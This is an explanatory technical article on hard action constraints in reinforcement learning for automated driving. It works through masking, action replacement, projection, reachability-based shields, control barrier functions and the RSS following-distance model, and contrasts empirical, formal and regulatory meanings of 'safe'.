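# Hard Action Constraints in Reinforcement Learning for Driving: What They Guarantee and What a Safety Case Requires

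## How hard action constraints work, and three meanings of "safe"

Reinforcement learning trains a program, such as one that drives a car, to make decisions by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. Trial and error can cause collisions, so a large part of the field studies how to restrict what the program may do. A hard action constraint is a restriction that applies at every step. A filter removes certain actions, such as a lane change into an occupied gap, so the car cannot carry them out. Papers often call the resulting system "safe", but they use the word for several different claims.

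### States, actions, rewards and policies

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step the learning program, or agent, observes a state *s* and picks an action *a*. The environment then moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on *s* and *a*, and it returns a number, the reward. The agent's goal is to maximise the expected return, a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less:

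$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*. In current work the policy is nearly always a neural network.

A car is driving in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway, with a slower truck 80 metres ahead. Once a second, the car picks one of four actions: keep speed, brake, change left or change right. The state contains the car's speed and lane, and the positions and speeds of the vehicles around it. The reward favours progress, so a policy trained on reward alone will tend to pull out and overtake. But another car is alongside in the left lane.

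### Masking, step by step

The policy network takes the state as input and outputs one score, called a logit, for each action. A softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose the probabilities are 0.20 for keeping speed, 0.10 for braking, 0.50 for changing lanes to the left and 0.20 for changing lanes to the right.

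A separate test now goes through the four actions. This is the safety function φ(s, a), which returns 1 for an action that it verifies as safe in the present state and 0 for any other. With a car alongside on the left, it returns 0 for the left lane change and 1 for the rest. The mask sets the probability of every action marked 0 to zero and rescales the others so that they again add up to one. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the masked policy as

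$$\pi_m(a|s) = \varphi(s,a)\,\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\sum_{a' \text{ allowed}} \pi(a'|s)}$$

The three allowed actions have a combined probability of 0.50. Dividing each one's probability by 0.50 gives 0.40 for keeping speed, 0.20 for braking and 0.40 for changing right. The left lane change, which the network had rated highest, now has probability zero, and the car draws its action from the other three. Masking doesn't change the proportions among the allowed actions, so keeping speed is still twice as likely as braking.

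Programmers usually do this before the softmax, by replacing the logit of a forbidden action with a huge negative number, such as minus one hundred million. The softmax then does the rescaling.

The formula is undefined when the safety function returns 0 for all four actions, because the denominator is then zero. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, uses "shield" for any runtime mechanism that blocks unsafe actions. It recommends a fallback for states with no safe action, such as a predefined braking action. On the motorway, the fallback could be a fail-safe manoeuvre, an action sequence the designers have verified in advance, such as braking to a stop in lane.

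### What masking does to learning

A mask that is active during training also changes what the network learns, and how it does so depends on the type of algorithm.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the network directly. When an action precedes a good return, the method raises that action's logit and lowers the others. Suppose the car keeps its speed and the return is good. The change to each logit is proportional to 1 minus the action's probability for the chosen action, and to minus the action's probability for every other. Without a mask, these values are +0.80 for keeping speed, −0.10 for braking, −0.50 for changing left and −0.20 for changing right. With the mask, they are +0.60, −0.20, 0 and −0.40, so the logit for changing left, the forbidden action, doesn't change. Huang and Ontañón (2020) worked a similar example in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*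 and proved that the masked update is a true policy gradient. The mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the standard theorem applies to the masked policy, and training therefore improves the network and the mask as a pair.

A programmer can draw actions from the masked probabilities but compute the update from the unmasked ones, a mistake that is easy to miss. Huang and Ontañón call this naive masking. It still blocks every forbidden action, but in their experiments the policy changed much more from one update to the next.

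Why not train without a mask and let the agent find out which actions are bad? Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, identify a cost of doing so. Suppose every training drive starts in the rightmost lane, where "change right" is impossible. Each update there pushes the action down, and because one set of network weights serves all states, it goes down in states the car has not yet visited too. By the time the car first reaches the left lane and needs to move back, the action may have all but vanished. Under two conditions (the invalid action is always worse than some valid one, and the network represents visited and unvisited states similarly) they prove that the action's probability on its first valid occurrence is at most

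$$\frac{e^{-K}}{n}$$

where *n* is the number of actions and *K* is the push accumulated over training. With four actions and K = 3, the bound is about 1.2 percent, against 25 percent at the start. The theorem assumes a simplified network, and the supporting experiments use computer games, so its size in driving is an open matter. The mechanism itself needs nothing more than shared weights.

Masking avoids this suppression, but the network never receives a signal about forbidden actions, so it does not learn to recognise them. Zabounidis and colleagues train an additional predictor for that reason. When Huang and Ontañón switched the mask off after training, their agents were still partly effective but chose many invalid actions. Removing the mask from a driving policy therefore produces a different, untested policy, so any safety claim has to be about the policy and mask together.

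Q-learning instead estimates a value Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*, and picks the action with the highest value. The update moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. A designer can apply the mask only when the car picks its action, or also inside the update, so that the update uses the best allowed action in the next state.

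Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, use a small example to show why it matters whether the mask is applied only when the car picks an action or also inside the Q-learning update. One branch of a decision tree leads to a return of +3 through an unsafe state or +1 by a safe path. The other branch leads safely to +2. In driving terms, the car could pull out and cut back in through a gap that is too small (+3), pull out and sit behind a slow column (+1), or stay in lane and overtake later (+2). Ordinary Q-learning gives pulling out a value of 3. If the mask is applied only when the car picks an action, the car pulls out, can't cut in, and gets +1. If the mask is also inside the update, pulling out has a value of 1 and waiting has a value of 2, so the car waits. The car obeys the constraint in both cases, but it gets a higher return in the second because its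 learned values account for the constraint.

### Replacement and projection

Masking acts before the agent chooses. Two other methods let the agent propose anything and correct the proposal afterwards.

In action replacement, the system checks each proposed action and substitutes a safe one if it fails the check. The substitute may be drawn at random from the safe actions or be a fixed fail-safe action. In the motorway example, half of all proposals are for the forbidden left lane change, and the replacement method determines which actions the vehicle takes instead.

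| Action | Before any filter | Masked | Random safe substitute | Braking as substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Brake | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Change left | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change right | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

With braking as the substitute, the car brakes six times in ten, although the network rated braking lowest. All three filters block the lane change equally well, but they produce noticeably different driving. Replacement also makes it unclear which action to credit during learning if the network proposed "change left", the car braked and nothing bad happened. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the action that the car executed. Krasowski and colleagues point out that this suits algorithms that can learn from another policy's behaviour but fits badly with those that expect data from their own. A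 common remedy is to apply a small penalty whenever the filter intervenes.

Replacement has the advantage of needing little computation. Masking requires the set of allowed actions before the agent chooses, whereas replacement with a fail-safe action requires only checking the agent's proposed action and having one fail-safe action ready. Krasowski and colleagues write that the fail-safe version is the only feasible one when there is no time to compute the whole set.

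Action projection replaces an unsafe proposal with the closest safe action. This requires a measure of distance, which is natural for a continuous command like acceleration but hard to define between "brake" and "change right". Suppose the car can command any acceleration from −8 to +3 metres per second squared, but only values up to +0.8 are currently safe. Projection turns commands of 1, 2 and 3 into 0.8. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. Because these unsafe proposals lead to the same executed action and earn the same reward, the agent can't learn from the reward which of them was closer to safe. The paper compares treating the filter as part of the environment with building it into the policy and computing gradients through it. Aliasing harmed the second design more, but with suitable corrections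 that design could match or beat the first.

Masks also exist for continuous commands. One of the designs in *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) shrinks the whole command range towards the centre of the safe range. With the figures above, commands of 1, 2 and 3 become about −0.53, 0.13 and 0.80. They stay distinct, which removes the aliasing, but a harmless command of 0 becomes mild braking at 1.2.

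### Penalties and limits on average cost

Masking, replacement and projection all enforce their constraint at each step. Most research on safe reinforcement learning instead uses soft constraints, which leave every action available and penalize the bad ones.

The simplest kind of constraint is a reward penalty. Suppose an overtaking manoeuvre earns 2 points and a collision loses 100. If moving into a tight gap causes a collision once in a hundred attempts, the expected penalty is only 1 point, so the agent learns to do it. Raising the penalty to 1,000 stops that, but the agent still gains on average from entering any gap with a collision risk below one in 500. An infinite penalty would in theory rule out every gap with any collision risk, but Kalweit and colleagues note that it can make training unstable with neural networks.

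A more principled version is the constrained Markov decision process. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define it as an ordinary decision process with one or more additional cost signals. The agent maximises its expected return *J* while the expected total cost stays within a budget *d*:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

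Many algorithms solve this by turning the cost back into a penalty with an adjustable weight, the Lagrange multiplier. The weight rises while the average cost is above the budget and falls when it is below.

The limit applies to the average cost, so a policy can meet it even if some episodes far exceed it. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example in which 90 of 100 episodes have a cost of zero and 10 have a cost of 100. The mean is 10, which is within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget. If the cost for the motorway car is 1 for a trip with a collision and 0 otherwise, and the budget is 0.01, a policy that crashes on one trip in a hundred meets the constraint exactly.

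Tetteh and Fleming also measured the effect in five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks. The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. That range overstates how far the worst episodes exceed the budget when a policy meets the average limit, because nearly all of these policies broke that limit too, with mean costs from 47 to 87 against the budget of 25. The exception was one algorithm on one task, which had a mean cost of 19 but averaged 139 in its worst tenth of episodes.

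In theory, a budget of zero means that violations have probability zero, because the cost is never negative and so nothing can offset a violation in the average. In practice, the agent discovers the constraint by violating it, and the finished policy satisfies it only approximately. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) makes the same criticism of aggregate limits and replaces them with a condition that must hold at every step. The survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise classifies collision avoidance for autonomous cars as a constraint on each state, rather than a cumulative or probabilistic one.

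The one real advantage of soft constraints, and the reason they are so common, is that they need no model of the traffic, because the agent learns the costs from experience. By contrast, a filter that certifies an action before the car takes it needs some model of the action's consequences.

### What a mask encodes

The masking formula guarantees only that the car never executes an action that the test has marked 0. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on the test, and tests in the literature differ a good deal.

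Some tests only check whether an action is valid. Huang and Ontañón masked illegal moves in a strategy game, and the motorway equivalent is masking "change left" in the leftmost lane. Such a mask saves training time, but the action would not have worked anyway. Other tests encode traffic rules or manners. Kalweit and colleagues trained a lane-changing agent under constraints for safety, keeping right and comfort, and their method can handle rules such as fewer than two lane changes in ten seconds. Their constraints on several future steps use costs that the agent has estimated from experience, so the results are approximate.

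Masks can also be learned. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) describes a system that learns from examples of violations which actions to block. The paper uses "infeasible" broadly, to cover unsafe, unethical and generally undesirable actions. Its rescaling formula is the same as the one above, so a blocked action has probability exactly zero. But the system only estimates which actions should be blocked, and the paper reports that it substantially reduced violations rather than eliminating them.

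A verified mask requires more than any of these. A simple rule might forbid a lane change whenever another vehicle is within 30 metres in the target lane. If a car is 60 metres behind and closing at 20 metres per second, the rule allows the lane change, but the car arrives three seconds later, quite possibly in the middle of the manoeuvre. The mask has enforced the rule correctly, but the rule was too weak. The safety function that Krasowski and colleagues define must check that every state the action could lead to is safe and leaves a safe way to continue. It may reject some safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one.

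### Three meanings of "safe"

For a masked driving policy, "safe" can mean that nobody observed a violation. Suppose a team runs the motorway car through 1,000 simulated drives and finds no constraint violations. This is constraint satisfaction, and it covers only those drives and the constraints the team chose to check. If the team checks only for actions the mask already forbids, finding none mainly confirms that the mask's code works.

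"Safe" can also refer to formal safety, a proof that within a mathematical model, no sequence of allowed actions leads from any permitted starting state to a forbidden one. The proof covers drives that nobody has simulated, which no number of test runs can do. It applies to a real road only if nothing happens there that the model excludes, a property researchers call conformance. The guarantee also depends on which states are chosen as forbidden. Krasowski and colleagues note that authors often weaken the specification to legal safety, under which a collision that other road users make inevitable does not count against the car.

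Driving standards use "safe" in another sense. Koopman's slides, *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (2025), give the automotive definition of safety, found for example in the standard ISO 26262, as the absence of unreasonable risk. *Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF)* (2023), a vocabulary entry from the British standards body BSI, applies the same phrase to hazards that arise when a function is inadequate for its task or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. UN News (2026) reported that new United Nations rules for automated driving require manufacturers to demonstrate that their system poses no unreasonable risk and to keep monitoring its performance after deployment. Koopman thinks this standard is too low. He reads it as meaning only that a vehicle is not dangerous enough to recall, and he compares it to food that is merely non-toxic, which few people would choose over edible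 food.

None of the three meanings of "safe" implies another. Society accepts most human drivers on the road, although no theorem proves them safe. A thousand simulations without a collision may never include a fast car approaching from behind. A proof may be correct but assume that the sensors detect every motorcycle. Even the fail-safe manoeuvre can be safe in one sense and not in another. A car that brakes to a standstill in the middle lane whenever it cannot verify another action may still satisfy its theorem, because under legal safety the driver behind is responsible for the rear-end collision, but an assessment of risk on the road has to count that collision.

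## What can be proved when the model is right

The guarantee for a masked policy comes from the safety function, the test that decides which actions the policy may choose from. If every action that passes the test leads to a state where at least one action passes again, the car can keep driving indefinitely without breaking its specification, whichever allowed action the neural network selects. Building such a test takes some care because the obvious design lacks this property.

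### Why looking one second ahead is not enough

A car travels at 30 metres per second towards a stopped lorry 60 metres ahead, with traffic on both sides. Once a second it either keeps its speed or brakes at up to 6 metres per second squared. The mask forbids any action that would cause a collision within the next second.

Keeping speed covers 30 metres, so the mask allows it, and the car is now 30 metres from the lorry. Keeping speed again would hit the lorry, so the mask allows only braking. After a second of braking, the car is 3 metres away and moving at 24 metres per second. Even under full braking it would travel another 21 metres in the next second, so the mask now forbids both actions, and the car is about to crash even though the mask has enforced its rule at every step.

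The car's stopping distance shows where things went wrong:

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{30^2}{2 \times 6} = 75 \text{ metres}$$

Even if the car had braked fully at 60 metres, it would still have hit the lorry at about 13 metres per second. The mistake came one second earlier, at 90 metres, when the car could still have stopped but the mask allowed it to keep its speed.

The fix is to allow an action only if the gap left afterwards is at least the stopping distance at the new speed. If the car keeps its speed for a second, it travels 30 metres and then needs 75 metres to stop, so this action requires a gap of 105 metres. If it brakes for a second, it travels 27 metres, slows to 24 metres per second and then needs 48 metres to stop, so braking requires a gap of 75 metres. Braking is therefore allowed whenever the car has room to stop, and the car still has room to stop afterwards.

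The table shows both masks from a starting gap of 110 metres, with a network that always selects constant speed unless the mask forces it to brake.

| Time | One-second mask | Stopping-distance mask |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 110 m, 30 m/s | 110 m, 30 m/s |
| 1 s | 80 m, 30 m/s | 80 m, 30 m/s |
| 2 s | 50 m, 30 m/s | 53 m, 24 m/s |
| 3 s | 20 m, 30 m/s, no action left | 32 m, 18 m/s |
| 4 s | collision | 17 m, 12 m/s |
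| 5 s | | 8 m, 6 m/s |
| 6 s | | 5 m, stopped |

### The proof by induction

Krasowski and colleagues give the general form of this argument. Let *S* be the set of states that meet the safety specification, for example all states without a collision. The provably safe actions in a state *s* are the ones that the safety function accepts:

$$A_\varphi(s) = \{a : \varphi(s,a) = 1\}$$

A state is provably safe if this set contains at least one action. The safety function may accept an action only if every state *s′* that could follow it satisfies

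$$s' \in S \quad \text{and} \quad A_\varphi(s') \neq \varnothing$$

If the car starts in a provably safe state, it has at least one accepted action, and the mask makes the policy pick one. Whatever the wind or the other drivers do within the model, the next state meets the specification and also has an accepted action. The same reasoning applies to each later state, so the car meets the specification for the whole drive. This argument fails for the one-second mask, which checks only that *s′* is free of collisions, not that the car has an accepted action there.

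The definition is circular, since accepting an action now depends on accepting one later. Designers can avoid this in two ways. The first is to compute a control invariant set in advance, which is a set of states that the car can always stay inside, and accept exactly those actions that are certain to keep the car in it. In the lorry example, this set consists of all states in which the gap is at least the stopping distance. The second is to have the car check, while driving, that the action begins a sequence that stays safe for a few seconds and ends in such a set. The last part of that sequence is the fail-safe manoeuvre.

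The proof doesn't use the network's weights, so the guarantee holds from the start of training, when the network acts more or less at random, and after every later update. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts this with verifying the trained policy, which would mean determining all the traffic situations a car could meet, checking the policy in each, and starting again after every update.

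As with any mask, the result still depends on the test. In *Enforcing Hard State-Dependent Action Bounds on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, De Cooman, Suykens and Ortseifen keep a simulated motorway driver's commands within limits that the designer sets for each state. They promise strong safety guarantees only "when correctly applied".

### How designers compute the safety function

A line of algebra is enough for a proof about one car and one stopped lorry. Real traffic has many moving vehicles whose drivers' plans are unknown, and there are four main ways to deal with it.

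Set-based reachability analysis computes every state a system could reach, given limits on what it can do. Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, use it in a filter for motorway driving, which plans two seconds ahead and replans every 0.4 seconds. It works in four steps:

1. The program predicts all the positions that each other vehicle could occupy over the two seconds. It considers physical limits on acceleration, the lanes and speeds open to the vehicle, and its duty to keep a safe distance. A position stays in the prediction only if all of these permit it.
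2. It computes an invariably safe set for the end of the two seconds. From a state in this set the car can avoid collisions without any time limit, for example because it has room to brake behind the vehicle in front.
3. It computes where the car itself could go without touching any predicted position.
4. Among the trajectories that stay in this free space and end in the invariably safe set, it picks the one closest to the network's proposal.

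If no such trajectory exists, the car keeps following the last one that passed. That trajectory ends in an invariably safe state, so the car always has a safe fallback.

The method handles arbitrary traffic situations, but it is slow. One pass took 473 milliseconds on average on a server, longer than the 400 milliseconds between replans, and predicting the other vehicles alone took 185 milliseconds. Wang and Althoff expect to speed it up by removing the Python layers from their code. The amount of computation depends heavily on how the program represents the sets. Krasowski and colleagues report that with the usual shapes, it grows only polynomially with the number of state variables. Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs reachability analysis, an older method, can handle sets of any shape, but its computation grows exponentially and becomes infeasible beyond about four variables, the number needed to describe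 the position and velocity of a single car in the plane.

Control barrier functions replace the search through future states with a single inequality. The designer finds a function *h* that is positive where the car has safety margin and zero at the edge of the safe set, and then limits how fast *h* may fall. For the lorry, the margin is the gap *g* minus the stopping distance:

$$h = g - \frac{v^2}{12}$$

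One possible rule is that *h* may not fall, per second, by more than its present value. If the car's acceleration is *a*, the margin changes at a rate of −*v* − *va*/6, and so the rule becomes

$$a \le 6\left(\frac{h}{v} - 1\right)$$

At 30 metres per second and a gap of 105 metres, the acceleration limit is zero, so the car may keep its speed but not accelerate. At 90 metres it must brake at 3 metres per second squared or more, and at 75 metres it must brake fully. The filter thus tightens the limit gradually, before full braking is the only option left. For many vehicle models, a computer can find the closest permitted command very quickly.

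The inequality assumes that the controller reacts continuously. At a gap of 120 metres, the inequality permits an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared. After one second at that acceleration, the car is 88.5 metres from the lorry and travelling at 33 metres per second, and it needs 90.75 metres to stop. A controller that acts in steps therefore needs an extra margin.

The larger difficulty is finding *h* at all. Krasowski and colleagues call this far from trivial when obstacles move, and the effort can grow exponentially with the size of the system. Wang and Althoff report that the barrier function they compared with their own method works only on motorways. It also assumes that vehicles ahead brake as hard as possible in their own lane, so it leaves out a car that moves over from the next lane. This omission hardly matters over a fraction of a second but does over longer planning horizons,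 and in their simulations the barrier method caused more collisions and road departures as the horizon grew.

In theorem proving, a person writes the car's motion and its control rules as logical formulas and proves with a computer's help that no collision can follow. The proof is done once, before the car drives, so during driving the program only has to check whether an action satisfies the proved conditions. According to Krasowski and colleagues' survey, Fulton and Platzer used this method to mask a learning agent's actions in adaptive cruise control. They also ran a model monitor, which compares each observed movement with the model and detects when the two don't match. The method requires expert labour and has so far handled only small tasks.

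A shield can use an automaton to enforce a rule that extends over time. An engineer writes the rule in temporal logic, such as "never change lanes twice within ten seconds", and a program converts it into an automaton that tracks how far a violation has progressed. Combined with a model of the traffic, the automaton defines a game between the car and an environment that always makes the worst possible move. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains how to solve this game backwards. The program first marks every state that violates a rule. It then marks every state in which, whatever the car does, the environment has a move into a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The unmarked states form a control invariant set, and the shield permits exactly the actions that are certain to keep the car inside it.

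The computation time is proportional to the size of the game, which grows exponentially with the number of cars. If a car can be at 100 positions and 30 speeds, it has 3,000 states. Two cars have 9 million, three have 27 billion, and four have 81 trillion. Current methods can handle billions of states. Designers can make the game smaller by leaving out details that don't affect safety, such as the destination, but a busy motorway is still too large without drastic simplification.

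### The safe following distance of RSS

A simpler approach is to fix in advance what other drivers might reasonably do, then derive the safe distance with school physics. The best-known model that does this is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents RSS as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, which is the duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others. RSS has five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, treat right of way as something others give, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid any crash you can avoid without causing another.

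The first rule leads to a formula. A car follows another in the same lane, and the one in front suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows, at $b_{\max}$. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react. In the worst case it is accelerating at *a* throughout that time, so it travels

$$v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2$$

and reaches a speed of $v_r + a\rho$. From then on it brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. Adding its braking distance and subtracting that of the car in front gives the minimum gap:

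$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, one behind the other, when the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The rear car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during its response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4. It travels 15.25 metres before braking and 120.1 metres while braking, and the front car needs 56.25 metres to stop. The safe distance between them is therefore about 79 metres.

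If the car in front can brake at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, it stops in 45 metres and the safe distance rises to about 90. If the rear car's designers assumed 8 and the driver in front brakes at 10, a rear car that kept exactly its 79 metres would, in the worst case, hit the stationary car at about 9.5 metres per second, or 34 kilometres per hour. The theorem would still be true, because it covers only lead cars that brake at 8 or less.

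Within its assumptions, RSS follows the pattern of the induction above. Whenever the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car must make the "proper response". During the response time it may drive in any way that keeps its acceleration at or below *a*. It must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Since a collision can only happen after the gap has become unsafe, and the proper response prevents one from then on, the rear car never hits the front car. *Vision Zero* (2019), a sequel on traffic flow, stresses that the proper response does not depend on the underlying driving policy. RSS can therefore act as a filter for a learned policy as easily as for a human driver.

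It also takes little computation. The program works out a limit on acceleration for each nearby vehicle separately, then applies the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the definitions so that these limits never conflict. If they had required a car to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind, the car could be required to accelerate and brake at the same time.

### The dispute over RSS

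Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined the formula in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. Intel funded the study and employed Weast, so the criticism comes partly from inside the project.

The formula compares where the two cars come to rest, which is enough if the front car brakes harder. Suppose instead that both cars travel at 30 metres per second and the rear car brakes at 8 metres per second squared but the front car only at 4, with the other values as before. The formula gives a minimum gap of zero because the rear car stops well behind the front one. But the rear car closes in by 1.9 metres before its speed falls to that of the front car. If they started one metre apart, they would collide before either stopped. The original proof assumed that the front car brakes harder, so it did not cover this case. Koopman and colleagues supply a corrected formula.

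That flaw is easy to fix, but the inputs are a harder problem because each depends on things the car can't measure well. Tyres, brake wear, overheating, puddles, bends and slopes all affect braking. On a 5 percent downhill slope, gravity reduces both cars' braking by about 0.5 metres per second squared, which raises the safe distance in the example from 79 to 93 metres. The two cars may also have different grip. The one in front may be braking on a cleared track in the snow while the one behind is on ice half a metre to the side.

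Koopman and colleagues computed the safe distance between two cars travelling at 25 metres per second under many combinations of braking ability. The distance is about 40 metres when both cars have good brakes, and 727 metres when the rear car is on ice and the front car's braking has no upper limit. A designer who wants one setting that is valid everywhere would have to use 727 metres even on a dry summer day. Some events violate the assumptions behind the calculation, such as a boulder stopping the front car instantly or a car sliding backwards down an icy hill.

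The paper proposes dividing the operational design domain into many small ones, called micro-ODDs, such as "flat, dry and between 54 and 56 miles per hour". Each has its own limits and its own proof, and the car switches between them as conditions change. This shifts the uncertainty to whether the car has picked the right micro-ODD, which is a matter of probability. The paper leaves the mathematics of switching to future work.

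Weast (2020), one of the same three people, gives the fullest statement of the defence in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*. He argues that a guarantee against every physically possible event would make the car useless, because the car would have to assume that every vehicle ahead brakes like a racing car and keep a huge distance at all times. He points out that human drivers instead assume what is reasonable and foreseeable, and that a society can set the parameters of RSS to match its own expectations. If the car in front brakes harder than assumed, the fifth rule still requires the following car to swerve if it can do so safely.

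The example supports his point about usefulness. With no assumed limit on the front car's braking, the safe distance rises from 79 metres to 135. If every car is 5 metres long and keeps the safe distance, a lane then carries about 770 cars an hour instead of 1,280. But this argument covers other drivers, not the rear car's own brakes or a wet patch under its tyres. Weast writes that if nothing else on the vehicle fails and everyone else stays within the assumed limits, only sensing failures could lead to a crash. This leaves out the road surface, which he and his co-authors had discussed at length the year before.

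Both sides agree that somebody has to choose the numbers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to do it.

### IEEE 2846 and the choice of assumptions

IEEE 2846, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in April 2022, is the nearest thing to an agreed procedure. IEEE's *Overview of P2846 20220117* (2022) illustrates the problem with road users who might jump sideways into the road at any moment. Under the standard, a car should expect only the behavior that experience makes reasonably foreseeable, rather than expect such a jump from everyone. For a set of common scenarios, the standard lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers of a safety model must consider.

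Choosing a value for each assumption is a separate task. IEEE (2024) describes a companion document, IEEE 3321, with guidance on finding values that fit the situation, updating them as the situation develops and validating the choice. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) applied the method of IEEE 2846 to recorded traffic and derived limits on how other road users move in particular scenarios. When a theorem uses such limits, its constants are estimates from data. If the hardest braking in a recording was 8 m/s², a proof that uses this value is valid for drivers like the recorded ones, but the recording may have missed drivers who brake at 10 m/s².

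According to *WG*, the web page of the responsible IEEE working group, the standard excludes perception and prediction errors from its scope and does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. An amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, keeps both limits.

### The retreat to legal safety

Even with perfect sensors and brakes, no choice of parameter values would rule out every collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway with vehicles on all sides. If one of them steers into the car, it cannot avoid a collision, and the only way to exclude such situations is not to drive.

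Researchers therefore exclude such collisions by proving only legal safety, which they define in different ways. Wang and Althoff assume that other road users obey traffic law. RSS requires somewhat more than the law does, because a car with a green light must still give way to someone who is visibly running a red one. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, compares excluding reckless drivers to assuming that no comet will hit the road. Both assumptions remove a case from the theorem in the same way, but reckless drivers are a more common hazard on motorways.

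Legal safety changes the computation as well as the wording of the claim. When Wang and Althoff's program predicts where other vehicles might be, it removes positions that a driver could reach only by failing to keep a safe distance. This gives the automated car more room, and often no action could be verified without it. If the program detects that a driver has broken an assumption, it drops that assumption for that vehicle, but by then the car may already be in a state that the program wrongly classified as safe using the smaller prediction.

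The cases the theorem excludes can be frequent. Wang and Althoff ran their filter with random actions in recorded motorway traffic, and 11.5 percent of the scenarios ended in a collision that they attributed to other vehicles. The theorem doesn't rule out any of these collisions. The figure doesn't estimate the risk on a real road, because random driving is a harsh test and recorded cars can't brake for the vehicle being tested.

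### The premises of the proof

The induction is valid, so any failure on a real road must come from a false premise. Each of the six premises is a claim about a particular car in particular traffic.

- The model must be conformant, though it can be much simpler than reality as long as it errs on the side of too many possibilities. Engineers check this against recorded drives, which can refute a model but can't show that it covers behaviour nobody has recorded.
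- Disturbances must stay within known bounds. If a wet road lowers the car's braking from 6 to 5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance from 30 metres per second grows from 75 to 90 metres, and the repaired mask from the lorry example no longer prevents a crash. For a disturbance with no upper limit, such as one that follows a bell curve, a hard guarantee is generally impossible.
- The car must observe its state to within a known error. Wang and Althoff allow for 0.1 metres in position and 0.1 metres per second in speed. No such margin covers a vehicle that the sensors miss entirely, and proofs that tolerate noisy perception need probabilities.
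- The drive must begin in a provably safe state. Wang and Althoff took their starting states from real drivers, and in 16.5 percent of the scenarios the filter could find no safe longitudinal motion from the first moment. They removed these before training. Some may have been safe in fact, since the method underestimates the safe set, but a system that takes over from a human driver can't choose its starting state.
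- The code must do what the mathematics describes. Krasowski and colleagues found that small rounding errors could leave action projection without a solution, and they warn that such errors can also let unsafe actions through. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) narrows the gap for RSS. It proves the following rule in a theorem prover, KeYmaera X, and then translates the rule into Python by steps that preserve the proof.
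- The computation must finish in time. At 30 metres per second, a car covers 14 metres during the 473 milliseconds that Wang and Althoff's filter needs on average. A simulator can wait for the answer.

Even if all six hold, the theorem guarantees only what is in its specification. A car that never leaves its parking space satisfies every proof in this section, and in practice a cautious safety function can push a car towards that extreme. Krasowski warns that with a loose formal specification, standing still may be the only action a program can verify at an urban junction. The theorem doesn't guarantee comfort either. In the table above, the car with the stopping-distance mask brakes as hard as it can for five seconds. If it had started braking at 120 metres, a steady 3.75 metres per second squared would have been enough, but the mask leaves that choice to the policy, which will brake early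 only if the reward favours a gentle stop.

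## What can be proved when risk or perception error remains

The stopping-distance mask works because nothing in the lorry example happens by chance. Suppose the designers add to the model a one-in-ten-million chance that a lorry swerves into the car as the car passes it. A mask that must exclude every collision now forbids overtaking. If every nearby vehicle has some tiny chance of causing a collision the car can't avoid, the mask excludes every action. Legal safety avoids this problem by leaving such events out of the theorem.

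A probabilistic guarantee accounts for the remaining risk and perception error and limits the total probability of a collision, for example to one in 100,000 trips. This limit has the same form as the budget in a constrained Markov decision process, but a shield enforces it on any policy, including an untrained one. The guarantee still holds only for the model, and it permits some collisions by design.

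### Why limiting each action does not limit total risk

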